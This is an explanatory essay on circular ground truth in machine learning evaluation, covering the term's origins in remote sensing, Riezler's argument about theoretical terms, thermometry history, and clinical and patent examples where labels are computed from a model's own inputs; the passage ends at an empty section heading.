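# Circular ground truth in machine learning evaluation

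## What is ground truth, and how can it be circular?

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that a project treats as correct. Developers use it to train a model and then to score it. The answer recorded for a single item (a photograph, a patient, a contract clause) is that item's reference label. An evaluation is circular when its reference labels depend on the same rule, knowledge, inputs or model as the system under test. A high score then shows that the system agrees with labels that share its source, but both can still be wrong.

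Projects rarely build such a test on purpose. But somebody has to produce the labels, and the people and tools best able to do so have often contributed to the model too.

### How a model gets its score

Most of the models discussed here learn from labelled examples. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a labelled example as some features (the inputs) together with a label. In one of its examples, the features are temperature, humidity and air pressure, and the label is a student's test result. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference.

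A flexible model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold some labelled items back. They usually split the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for the final score. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) reserves the word "test" for data that play no part in development. Once developers use the scores on a set of items to choose a version, those items have become part of development.

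The most familiar score is accuracy, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the label recorded for that case. Google's glossary gives the example of a tumour classifier with 477 cases, sorted by label into rows headed "Tumor (ground truth)" and "Non-Tumor (ground truth)". The model matches the label in 18 of the 19 tumour cases and 452 of the 458 non-tumour cases, so its accuracy is 470 out of 477, or 98.5%. If a radiologist had labelled a harmless shadow as a tumour and the model had made the same mistake, that case would count as one of the 18 correct predictions.

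The formula makes the same point. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the error of a model $f$ on an evaluation set $D_e$ as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the input for item $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a penalty for a mismatch. With a penalty of 1 for every mismatch and 0 otherwise, this is simply one minus accuracy. They then list what must hold before the average is a fair estimate of the model's error on new items. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

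Even if all of that holds, the estimate is still of the mismatch between $f(x)$ and $y$, where $y$ is whatever the labelling procedure would have recorded for the new item. The formula does not include the true answer. Measured accuracy therefore equals true accuracy, the share of items the model gets right, only if the labels are correct or their errors cancel out.

### From measurement on the spot to recorded judgement

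The phrase "ground truth" suggests more than this because of its history. Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, traces it to an 1833 poem by Henry Ellison, where it meant a fundamental truth. The technical sense seems to come from military reconnaissance. CIA files from early 1964 use it for the actual state of the land beneath an airborne sensor, and one file includes a request for hourly weather reports, flash photographs, airport logs and an analysis of the exposed materials in each target area. The earliest civilian use that Woodhouse cites is in a 1965 conference volume on remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites.

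In remote sensing, the "ground" in "ground truth" was literal. When a satellite image suggested wheat, somebody went to the field and looked. The visit was useful because a person in a field and a sensor in orbit tend to make different errors. In *Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment*, a study connected with choosing sites for nuclear power plants, the key factor in any accuracy assessment is that the method for determining ground truth must be independent of the remote sensing data. An independent reference is a label from a procedure that relies neither on the system under test nor on the assumptions built into it.

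Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that the term "ground truth" had "fallen into disfavor", partly because field data sometimes contained errors. Hoffer preferred "surface observations", and also questioned whether data read off large-scale aerial photographs should be called ground truth at all. The doubt about photographs is an early form of the circularity problem. According to Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, the reference data for a satellite map now often come from people interpreting other, finer-grained images.

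Meanwhile, field records had begun to be used to train computer classifiers as well as check them. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information* (Joyce, 1978), a NASA manual, gave instructions for collecting records for this "supervised approach" to classifying land cover. Modern machine learning works the same way, and it adopted the term "ground truth". Woodhouse counted about 6,088 remote sensing articles that use the term and 22,302 in computer science and engineering.

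In machine learning, ground truth is usually a judgement that someone wrote down. The compilers of ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision during the 2010s, took pictures from web searches and had at least ten paid online workers label each one. They threw out labels on which the workers disagreed. Each picture kept a single label, although Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones.

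Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used mushroom dataset that takes its labels from a field guide. Its compiler classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. That is sensible for people picking mushrooms to eat, but the dataset no longer shows which mushrooms these were. A model that calls one of them edible is therefore marked wrong, even though nobody knows whether it is edible.

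*Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) surveys recent usage of the term "ground truth". Some researchers still use it to mean the best available outside measure, while others use it for whatever labels people or programs assign. Where a generative model has produced both the data and the labels, neither may be based on an observation of the world.

### The complaint about data quality

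If labels are judgements, we need to know how good they are. Aroyo, Lease and colleagues (2021), in *Data Excellence for AI*, complained that label quality is "often circularly defined" through the same ground truth on which developers test their models. In a longer abstract, also in *Data Excellence for AI*, Lease and Paritosh (2022) add that annotated data define the ground truth for both training and testing, and credit the point to a 2014 paper by the computational linguist Stefan Riezler.

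Suppose a team wants to check the quality of its labelled film reviews. It trains a model on most of the reviews, tests it on the rest, and the model scores 95%. But if the instructions led annotators to mark sarcastic reviews as positive, the training and test labels both contain that error. A model that learns the error scores higher on the test, and the team takes the 95% as a sign that its data are clean.

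Aroyo and colleagues distinguish between how well a model fits a dataset and how well the dataset fits the real problem. Accuracy and similar measures describe only the first. Suppose two worlds have the same data file, but all the labels are true in one world and a fifth are false in the other. The same model would get the same score in both, because the calculation uses only the predictions and the labels, which are identical.

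A high score on held-out items means that the labels follow some pattern in the inputs, because a model can't reliably predict random labels. That pattern may not be the one the labels were meant to capture.

Aroyo and colleagues separate three properties that are often grouped together as "quality". Fidelity is how well the dataset represents reality. Validity is how well the data help explain what they are supposed to be about. Researchers can examine it by comparing the data with outside measures, as education researchers compare school grades with students' later outcomes. Reliability is whether a second round of collection would give the same data. Only reliability can be checked within the labelling process, which may be partly why researchers so often have to use it in place of the other two.

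### Four routes to a circle

Circular ground truth is a data quality problem that concerns where a test's labels came from. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, lists "Circular Evaluation" among its failure patterns. It defines this as a test whose cases or labels come from the model, prompt or developer being measured, or whose criteria someone chose after seeing the results. There are four main ways labels can come to depend on what the test measures.

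- A formula computes the label from inputs that the model also receives. For example, a clinic's software records obesity whenever weight divided by height squared reaches 30, and a model with access to weight and height then "predicts" obesity almost perfectly. Weight and height are defining features here, inputs from which the formula produced the label.
- The same experts, or the same theory, shape both the labels and the model. A model that learns from clinicians' diagnoses can score well on more of their diagnoses by reproducing their habits, as Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, observes, and still fail against independently verified ones.
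- A model writes the labels or grades the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper that warns against exactly this, discloses that its own code-quality benchmark has human scores for 15 of 54 items and a model's scores for the other 39.
- People correct the labels only where a model disagrees with them. A team reviews the 100 test items that its model "got wrong", sides with the model on 40 of them, and reports a higher score without having looked at a single item on which model and label agreed.

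These mistakes look different and call for different remedies, but they all do damage through shared errors, which are items that the model and the label get wrong in the same way, so that the model's mistake counts as a success. Selective correction can do this damage without anyone intending it. Each of the 40 changes may be right, but the review never reaches the shared errors because nothing flags them.

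### How this differs from noise and leakage

Two better-known problems also spoil test scores, and it is easy to mistake circularity for either.

Random label noise is error unrelated to the model, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong box. It usually lowers a good model's score, because some of the model's correct answers are marked wrong. Errors that the labels share with the model raise its score instead. Foody simulated a classifier that was right 85% of the time and scored it against a nearly perfect reference for mapping water. The share of water it appeared to find rose to almost 89% when the reference's few errors tended to fall on the same cases as the classifier's, and dropped below 85% when the errors were independent.

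Repeating the labelling also reveals noise. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022) point out in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* that standard evaluation assumes labels are reproducible, which a second round of labelling tests. But a circular label can be perfectly reproducible. The clinic's obesity formula returns the same answer every time, and two doctors with the same training may well make the same mistake.

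Leakage occurs when test items, or information drawn from them, reach the model before the test. Baygin and colleagues describe developers who choose features using the whole dataset before splitting it, and studies in which recordings from one person end up in both the training and test sets, so the model can recognise the person. A proper split or new test items can fix leakage, but neither fixes a circular test. If the obesity model were tested on a million new patients, the same formula would still label all of them.

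*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) also distinguishes circularity from leakage, but uses "circularity" more broadly, for the way a benchmark gradually changes what researchers count as the capability being measured. This could happen even with flawless labels, so it differs from the problem of labels that depend on the system under test.

### A matter of degree

Vasquez treats the independence of labels as a spectrum, and real cases vary along it. In the paper's experiment, Vasquez trained models to assign subject categories to records in the US Department of Energy's archive of scientific reports, using the archive's working labels. For broad categories, the models reached an F1 score of about 0.64 against more labels of the same kind, but only about 0.37 against labels that Vasquez had reviewed by hand. F1 combines the rates of missed and spurious labels, and a perfect score is 1.

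The score fell, as one would expect if the first score was partly circular, but the size of the drop calls for caution. Vasquez alone reviewed the 1,000 records, so some of the drop may reflect one person's reading of the categories. The score for fine-grained subjects fell much further, from 0.54 to 0.03, but Vasquez also switched to a stricter scoring rule there between the two measurements, and the switch may have affected the broad categories too.

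Weather forecasting is a milder case. WeatherBench, a standard benchmark, scores forecasting models against a global record called ERA5. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe ERA5 as hourly measurements combined with forecasts from a physical model, HRES, which fill gaps and correct errors. HRES is also one of the forecasting systems that newer models have to beat, so it is scored against a record that its own forecasts helped produce. Those forecasts presumably influence the record more where instruments are sparse. Freiesleben and Zezulka do not call this circular, and the measurements probably keep the record accurate most of the time. GraphCast, a neural network, still outscored HRES on several measures.

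When a model has written the questions, a common way to reduce circularity is to use different models to answer and judge them. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses GPT-5 Mini to generate the items, seven other models to answer them, and a panel of three to judge. The paper argues that this removes the circularity because the models share no training pipeline. The arrangement is better than using one system in all three roles, but GPT-5, one of the models tested, comes from the same company as GPT-5 Mini, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. The paper also argues that errors in the reference answers affect all models equally and so don't change the ranking. That would follow only if every model were equally likely to share GPT-5 Mini's errors, and this assumption is least safe for a close relative such as GPT-5.

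## Why does a circular label stop a test from being a test?

A test of a claim has to be able to fail when the claim is false. *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics* (Riezler, 2014) argues that circular labels prevent this, basing the argument on a puzzle from the philosophy of physics. In the study of language, somebody has to decide both how to represent a sentence and which label it deserves, though machine learning researchers usually treat their pairs of inputs and labels as given. Riezler worries about cases where one theory guides both decisions.

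### Theoretical terms and the seesaw

Joseph Sneed described the puzzle in 1971, and Wolfgang Stegmüller developed it. They called a quantity theoretical with respect to a theory $T$ if every known way of measuring it presupposes that $T$ is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), a method presupposes a law if supposing the law false would remove our usual justification for the method. Force is theoretical in classical mechanics because every way of finding the force on a particle uses Newton's laws of motion or a law about some special force. We can measure distance without any of those laws, so it is not theoretical in classical mechanics.

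If force is just whatever produces acceleration, and we find it by multiplying mass by acceleration, then no experiment could ever contradict Newton's second law, $F = ma$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in Physics* (2002) avoids this problem by using the law of gravitation as a second way to calculate the force, from masses and distances, so that $F = ma$ might turn out false.

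Riezler explains the puzzle with Stegmüller's miniature theory of balance. For objects $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in balance around a pivot, the theory's central law is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(a_i)\,g(a_i) = 0$$

where $g$ is an object's weight and $d$ its distance from the pivot, with distances on one side counted as negative. Suppose some children sit on a level seesaw and we want to check the law. A tape measure gives the distances. For the weights, suppose that we have only a beam balance. To read a weight off it, we must assume that the beam, the child and the counterweight obey the law of balance. So we can confirm that the seesaw obeys the law only by assuming that something else does, and checking that second object would again require weights. A spring scale breaks the circle, because it gives the weight through the stretch of a spring, which follows a different law.

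An invented example shows how badly a circular label can mislead. Suppose the law is false, and balance really depends on weight times the *square* of distance. We weigh two children on a steelyard, a scale with a sliding counterweight. Each child hangs one metre from the pivot. We slide a one-unit counterweight along the other arm until the beam is level, then use the false law to calculate the child's weight from the counterweight's distance to the pivot.

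| | Heavier child | Lighter child |
|---|---|---|
| True weight (units) | 36 | 16 |
| Distance at which the seesaw balances | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| Steelyard reading | 6 | 4 |
| Steelyard reading × distance | 6 | 6 |
| Spring-scale reading × distance | 36 | 24 |

The false law fits the steelyard's weights perfectly, and would for any pair of children, because the error in the weights exactly cancels the error in the law. Weights from the spring scale immediately show that the law is false.

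I chose a steelyard because a balance with equal arms would also have caught the mistake, a point missing from the original example. Equal distances cancel out, so the balance reads 36 and 16 under either law. Using it still requires an assumption about balance, but not the disputed one. Whether a measurement spoils a test therefore depends on which part of the theory the measurement relies on.

For a theory as broad as mechanics, there may be no equivalent of the spring scale. Sneed's answer was to claim only that *some* set of weights makes the law hold, and that each object keeps its weight from one seesaw to the next. Suppose Anna balances Ben when Ben sits twice as far out as she does, and Ben balances Carl when Carl sits one and a half times as far out as Ben. Carl should then balance Anna when he sits three times as far out as she does. If they balance at two and a half times instead,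 no set of weights fits and the claim is false. Consistency checks like this can refute a theory, but several incompatible theories may pass them. The squared law also predicts three times, with different weights, so balancing people one against one can't show which of the two laws is right.

### From weights to labels

Riezler writes a typical language model of the time as

$$f(x; w, \phi) = \arg\max_{y} F(x, y; w, \phi)$$

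Here $F$ scores how well a label $y$ fits an input $x$, and the model chooses the label with the highest score. The features $\phi$ are the properties of the input and label that the model can use, and training sets their weights $w$. In 2014, experts commonly designed the features by hand and often assigned the labels too.

Linguists call an implication a presupposition if it survives negation. "Anna stopped smoking" implies that Anna used to smoke, and so does "Anna did not stop smoking". "Anna bought a red car" implies that Anna bought a car, but the negated sentence does not, so this is an ordinary entailment. A linguist might use this negation test to label a thousand sentences, then build a classifier that has the test's result as a feature. The classifier will score well even if the test is wrong about some kinds of sentence, because the labels will contain the same errors.

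Riezler thinks the problem is worse when one person does every step, as can happen with treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. The same person writes a grammar, picks the correct structure for each sentence from the analyses the grammar offers, and designs the features of the model that will learn to choose between them. If the grammar lacks the right structure for a sentence, the labels will lack it too, and no parser will lose points for missing it.

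Riezler concludes that we cannot make empirical statements in such cases, and that high accuracy shows that an expert or a group of experts has applied the same implicit knowledge consistently in different roles, "but not more". The second claim seems to me easier to defend than the first. The linguist's classifier could have scored badly, for instance if the linguist had applied the negation test carelessly. Its score is therefore evidence of consistency, but it can't be evidence against the negation test.

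To avoid the circularity, Riezler adapts a demand that Peter Finke made of linguistics in 1979, and calls it the criterion of T-non-theoretical grounding. A practical version from the philosopher Ulises Moulines requires an accepted way of determining the term in some other theory $T'$, and a link that lets us carry the values from $T'$ over to $T$. For the seesaw, $T'$ is the theory of springs, and the link is that the spring and the seesaw respond to the same weight. For a model that looks for cancer in scans, $T'$ might be what pathologists know about cells under a microscope, and the link is the assumption that the biopsy tissue came from the spot that looks suspicious in the scan. If the needle missed that spot, the label is wrong even though it is independent of the model, so the criterion does not guarantee true labels.

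Riezler names three ways to avoid circular ground truth: using lay annotators who work from explicit instructions, scoring a system by its effect on an outside task, and using data that people produced for their own purposes.

A later book keeps the idea with less of the philosophical machinery. Riezler and Hagmann (2021), in *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*, treat a prediction as a measurement and take over a rule from the philosophy of science, that the quantity we want to measure and the quantities we start from must be disjoint. Their example is a particle of known mass $m(p_0)=1$ that hits a resting particle $p$ of unknown mass. Conservation of momentum gives

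$$m(p) = \frac{v(p_0,t_1) - v(p_0,t_2)}{v(p,t_2)}$$

where $v$ is velocity, $t_1$ is before the collision and $t_2$ after it. This works as long as we can measure the velocities without already knowing $m(p)$. A model breaks the rule when its inputs include whatever defined the label, as when patent citations decide which patents count as relevant and also go into the model.

### Is any measurement free of theory?

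One objection is that the spring scale also relies on theory. We trust it because we believe that springs stretch in proportion to the load and that this one hasn't worn out. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued at the start of the twentieth century that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. When a prediction fails, we learn that at least one hypothesis in the group is false, but not which one.

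The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they likewise proposed an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity.

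Riezler mentions in a footnote that critics of Sneed's school drew on Duhem and Quine to argue that it exaggerates the problem of theoretical terms, since every measurement depends on some theory. I think the critics are right that the spring scale offers no theory-free foundation, but the argument about labels requires only that the reference can differ from the model's output where the model is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers did not know at first which assumption to blame, but they knew that something was wrong. If they had calculated the planet's positions from Newton's theory instead of observing them through a telescope, they would have found no discrepancy and had no reason to look for Neptune.

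If the cancer model's prediction differs from the biopsy result, either could be wrong, and someone has to find out which. If the label comes from a radiologist who misses the same cancers as the model, the label and the prediction will agree on those cases, and nobody will check them.

Scientists often deal with the problem by using a different instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses an experimenter who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The test looks viciously circular because the thermometer itself works only because mercury expands. To address this, the experimenter can first calibrate it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not rely on the law of thermal expansion.

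That remedy is harder to apply when a whole theory is in question. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn pointed out that scientists usually accept a theory long before they have good measurements to test it, and then use the theory to judge the measurements. John Dalton held that elements combine in whole-number proportions, which conflicted with some of the best measurements available. Later chemists assumed that Dalton was right and improved their techniques accordingly. This is uncomfortably close to correcting a test set wherever a trusted model disagrees with it. Kuhn concluded that measurements can't test a theory in isolation, only against a rival that tries to explain the anomalies. The equivalent in machine learning would be to compare two models on the same labels, which is fair only if the labels don't share more errors with one model than with the other.

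### Thermometers without a true thermometer

Thermometry is the best evidence I know of that people can work their way out of a circular problem without an independent standard. Hasok Chang tells its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Nobody can see temperature, so we infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of liquid. To do that we need a law connecting the two, and to test the law we would already have to know the temperature.

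Thermometer makers could fix 0 and 100 degrees at the freezing and boiling points of water, but thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, reproduces a comparison in which an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26 when a mercury thermometer read 50.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He mixed hot and cold water in known amounts, calculated the temperature of the mixture, and checked which thermometer came closest. At a calculated 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each further degree. Dalton and others rejected this assumption, and it was hard to see how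 anyone could check it without a thermometer they already trusted.

Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s with a weaker requirement, that thermometers of one type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 354 and another, made with a different glass, read 360.5. Two air thermometers, which Regnault had filled to different densities, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. The test assumed hardly anything about heat except that a thing has only one temperature at a time. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside the air apparatus to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the correction was small and the test concerned only whether the final readings agreed.

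The test can rule out a bad instrument, but one that passes may still be wrong. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* observes that Regnault showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it correct. If air expanded unevenly as it warmed, two air thermometers would make the same error and still agree, much like the seesaws under the squared law. NYU also raises the possibility that several types of thermometer could each have passed while disagreeing with one another. In fact, a thermometer containing a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 320 degrees.

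People then slowly corrected their measurements through a process Chang calls epistemic iteration. They started with a rough ordering of things from hot to cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with it, and sometimes used those instruments to correct it. Better instruments allowed sharper tests of theories of heat, and better theories led to better instruments. In the 1850s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of ideal heat engines, and then estimated how far real gas thermometers departed from the definition. The experiments he relied on for that estimate also required thermometers. The process was circular throughout, but people clearly learned to measure temperature.

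Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that all measurement develops like this, including tests of the sense of smell, so the lesson may well extend to labels. If so, a project can start from flawed labels and improve them. But I have two worries about the comparison with thermometers. First, Regnault compared air thermometers at a series of points from 0 to about 340 degrees, whereas teams that correct a test set often check only the labels their model disagrees with. Second, agreement is more informative when the instruments could easily have disagreed. Riezler notes that expert annotators can agree because they share unwritten knowledge, so agreement between two annotators from the same laboratory, like agreement between two air thermometers, is less informative than agreement between annotators who have less in common.

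Some fields are also better placed than others to do this kind of work. *Pluralizing measurement*, a case study of how scientists determined the flattening of the Earth, concludes that the severity of such problems depends on how much control scientists have over prediction and experiment. Regnault could repeat an experiment the next day, but a team with ten-year-old scans and no record of what happened to the patients has much less evidence to work with.

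### Do learned features break the circle?

Riezler's argument depends on an expert designing the features, but few developers of language systems still work that way. A neural network receives nearly raw text and learns its own internal features in training, so nobody has to program the negation test into it.

This does weaken the argument somewhat. A network may pick up on regularities that the annotators never thought of, and when these lead it away from the labels, the disagreement at least becomes visible. (The score will still count it as an error, even if the network is right.)

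But the annotators' theory can reach the model in other ways. The most direct is through the training labels. If the linguist's thousand sentences are split into a training set and a test set, the network learns to imitate the negation test from the training set, and imitating it raises the network's score on the test set. A large language model may have been trained on textbooks that explain the negation test. A developer who pastes the annotation guidelines into the model's instructions also supplies the theory, as the feature designer did in 2014. High accuracy would then show that the model can follow the guidelines, which may be what the developer wants to know, but it would not be evidence that the guidelines are right.

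Riezler and Hagmann make a different argument, in which the change in technology matters less. They look at the raw inputs rather than what the network does with them internally, and point out that even raw inputs are usually the product of earlier measurement. A patient's file, for example, contains laboratory results and diagnostic codes. If a clinician's judgement shaped both the codes and the label, a network that learns its own features will learn the connection as readily as one with features designed by hand, and perhaps more readily, since no designer is there to notice that one of the inputs reveals the label.

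### What if there is no true answer?

So far I have assumed that some fact determines whether a label is right or wrong. Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, proposes dropping this assumption. Many researchers accept that the true target of a task may be ambiguous or impossible to define. Yang goes further and posits that the true target "does not objectively exist in the real world as a universally ...".

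Yang wants to replace the single authoritative label with "democratic supervision", in which domain experts, machine learning practitioners and laypeople all contribute. Each item gets at least two "inaccurate true targets", each of which captures some of the facts about it. Developers then assess a model by how logically consistent it is with the facts in that set of targets. Yang tests this on finding bicycle lanes in street images, with the researchers in the role of people who don't know how to recognise one.

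If Yang is right, part of the complaint about circularity no longer applies, because a score can't hide a gap between the labels and the truth if there is no truth. But the position is milder than it first sounds, because it concerns a "universally accessible" target, and a target that nobody can access may still exist. Yang also says that one can adopt the assumption where a target does exist, which makes it more of a working method than a claim about the world. The formal definition still refers to an underlying target $t^*$, of which each label captures a part, though Yang describes $t^*$ as only a conceptual reference that need not exist. Even so, I find it hard to see what would make a label inaccurate if there were no target.

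The position suits some tasks much better than others. Whether a joke is funny probably has no answer beyond how people react to it, so a spread of reactions is a better reference than one expert's verdict. But a city's traffic plan would settle most doubtful cases about bicycle lanes, and whether a tumour is malignant doesn't depend on what annotators think. Even for the joke, it matters where the reactions came from. If ten contributors all looked at the model's rating before giving their own, the reference would still be circular, even if their ratings varied.

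## What happens when a label is computed from the model's own inputs?

Intensive-care doctors grade a patient's liver from 0 to 4 using a single blood test, which measures bilirubin, a yellow pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood.

| Bilirubin (mg/dl) | Liver score |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | 0 |
| Over 1.2, up to 1.9 | 1 |
| Over 1.9, up to 5.9 | 2 |
| Over 5.9, up to 11.9 | 3 |
| Over 11.9 | 4 |

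The liver score is one of six organ scores that add up to SOFA, a common measure of organ failure. Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Under Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition, a patient has sepsis if they have a confirmed or suspected infection and their organ function has worsened, which in practice usually means a SOFA total of at least 2.

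Hospitals rarely record exactly when sepsis began, so researchers who want a model to predict it tend to apply the definition of sepsis to old patient records and use the result as the label. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) cites a review of 22 sepsis prediction studies, 21 of which computed their labels by rule. The models also received the blood tests used in the definition as inputs, so bilirubin is a defining feature, like weight and height in the clinic's obesity records.

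### A network that learned a lookup table

Hagmann and colleagues measured the effect using records of 620 patients from a surgical intensive-care unit in Mannheim, Germany. They computed the liver scores from the table and held back about a fifth of the roughly 404,000 measurement points for testing.

The first model was a simple statistical one whose inputs were two liver enzymes, a clotting test and the platelet count, all of which correlate with the liver score. It explained 26% of the variation in the scores. With bilirubin as a fifth input, it explained 100%, and the influence of the other four dropped to zero. The model's learned curve for bilirubin rose in steps at the thresholds in the table.

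A neural network behaved in much the same way. With 43 inputs, including bilirubin, it predicted the right score for 97% of the test points. A second network, without bilirubin, was right for 76%, which is no better than always predicting 0, because about 76% of the test labels are 0. When the team replaced every bilirubin reading in the test data with the average, the first network predicted 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy also fell to about 76%.

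The table defines the liver score, so these labels are true and the 97% is accurate. But anyone who has the bilirubin reading can use the table and get the right score every time, so the network is a slightly worse version of something the hospital already has. The figure becomes misleading when someone takes it as evidence of more, for instance that the network could grade a liver before the lab result comes back or that it has found new warning signs.

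Computing a label from the model's own inputs differs somewhat from leakage. In *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) describe a model that predicts death whenever staff have switched off the ventilator within the past hour. That input doesn't belong in an early-warning system. Bilirubin, however, is a proper input for assessing a liver, whether a doctor or a model does it. It causes a problem only because the label is also computed from it.

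### Patent citations

Something similar has happened in patent law. Patent applicants must cite earlier patents that bear on whether their invention is new, and an examiner then refines the list. To build large datasets for automatic search, researchers grade the earlier patents by their connection to the new one. A patent on the same invention in another country gets a 3, one the examiner cited gets a 2, one only the applicant cited gets a 1, and the rest get a 0.

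In CLEF-IP 2010, a competition for patent search systems, one team extracted the applicant's citations from the new patent and added them to its search results. Other researchers later objected because those citations overlapped with the ones used to determine the right answers.

In *False perfection in machine prediction*, Hagmann and Riezler (2021) recreated the problem with 2,000 patents and about 425,000 pairings of these patents with earlier documents. Each pairing had two measures of textual similarity and three yes-or-no flags, one for each kind of connection. A neural network separating relevant patents from irrelevant ones reached an F1 score of 100%. When the researchers set all the flags to zero in the test data, F1 fell to 0%.

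The 0% understates how well a network can do without the citation flags, because a zero in those fields means "no citation" rather than "unknown". The network had learned that unconnected patents are irrelevant, so it presumably rejected everything. The average bilirubin reading was likewise a false reading rather than a blank. A fairer figure is the 75.9% reached by a network that never had the flags and used only textual similarity. A network whose only flag was for applicants' citations, which do exist when an application arrives, reached 83%. Adding the examiner's citations brought the score to nearly 100%, but those citations come from the search that the software is meant to help with.

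### A test for defining features

In both cases the researchers knew the labelling rule. Someone who downloads a dataset may not, so Hagmann and colleagues devised a test that looks for defining features in the data. It uses generalised additive models, which have the form

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} f_k(x_k)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $x_1, \dots, x_p$ are the inputs, and $g$ is a fixed function that can leave a numerical score unchanged. Each $f_k$ is a curve the model learns for one input. Because the model adds the curves together, a person can plot each one separately, and an input whose curve is flat at zero contributes nothing.

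The test also needs a measure of how well a model reproduces the labels. For a numerical score this is

$$D^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y^n - \mu^n)^2}{\sum_n (y^n - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y^n$ is the label of item $n$, $\mu^n$ is the model's value for it and $\bar{y}$ is the average label. A model that always gives the average gets 0, and one that reproduces every label gets 1. This is the "variation explained" in the liver example.

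1. Fit an additive model to each subset of the candidate inputs. Among the models with $D^2$ close to 1, choose the simplest. For the liver score this was the model with bilirubin alone. Each further input raised the measure of complexity from about 101 to about 110 and improved nothing.
2. Put the other inputs back and check that their curves go flat, which the researchers call nullification.

The second step distinguishes a defining feature from a strong predictor. Other inputs can help explain the variation that a strong predictor leaves unexplained, but bilirubin leaves no variation for them to explain.

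The test also works on a finished model whose training data are secret. The tester runs the model on some records and fits additive models to its predictions as if they were labels. For the network that had bilirubin in training, an additive model with bilirubin alone reproduced 99% of the variation in the predictions. For the network without it, the best additive model reached only 39% and the other inputs kept their influence, so the test raised no false alarm. The tester's records must include bilirubin, even if the model's owner won't say whether the model used it.

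### Where the test struggles

A sum of separate curves can't represent every rule. The kidney score is the worse of two grades, one for creatinine (a waste product in the blood) and one for urine output. If urine output has almost stopped, the score is 4 regardless of creatinine, so the effect of one input depends on the other. The test still identified both inputs, but the fit reached only 95%, compared with 25% without them. The procedure sets no cut-off for "close to 1", and a more complicated rule would make it harder to tell a defining feature from a very good predictor.

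Correlated inputs cause a different problem. In the Mannheim data, most patients with dangerously high creatinine also produced little urine, so creatinine alone decided the score in few cases. The curve for urine followed the official steps well, but the curve for creatinine followed them only roughly. When Hagmann and Riezler ran the test on a network's kidney predictions, they reported urine and bilirubin as the best pair, although bilirubin is not part of the kidney score. This may be a slip in the text, since they later name creatinine and urine as the circular features.

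For full Sepsis-3 labels, the test flagged suspected infection, which raised the fit from 6% to 98%, but missed SOFA, the other half of the definition. Only 522 of the 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below 2, so infection nearly always meant a sepsis label in this unit. Missing SOFA did little harm in Mannheim, where SOFA and the remaining inputs explained hardly anything without the infection field. In a hospital with healthier patients, more of the labels would depend on SOFA, and someone who had relied on the Mannheim result would have left it among the model's inputs.

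Finally, someone has to choose the candidate inputs, and 43 inputs have about 8.8 trillion subsets. Hagmann and colleagues therefore shortlisted five or six inputs that correlated strongly with the label. An input that matters only in combination with another may correlate weakly and be left out. Hagmann and Riezler recommend that the people who compute labels publish the rule, which would make this much easier.

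### When the label depends on doctors' orders

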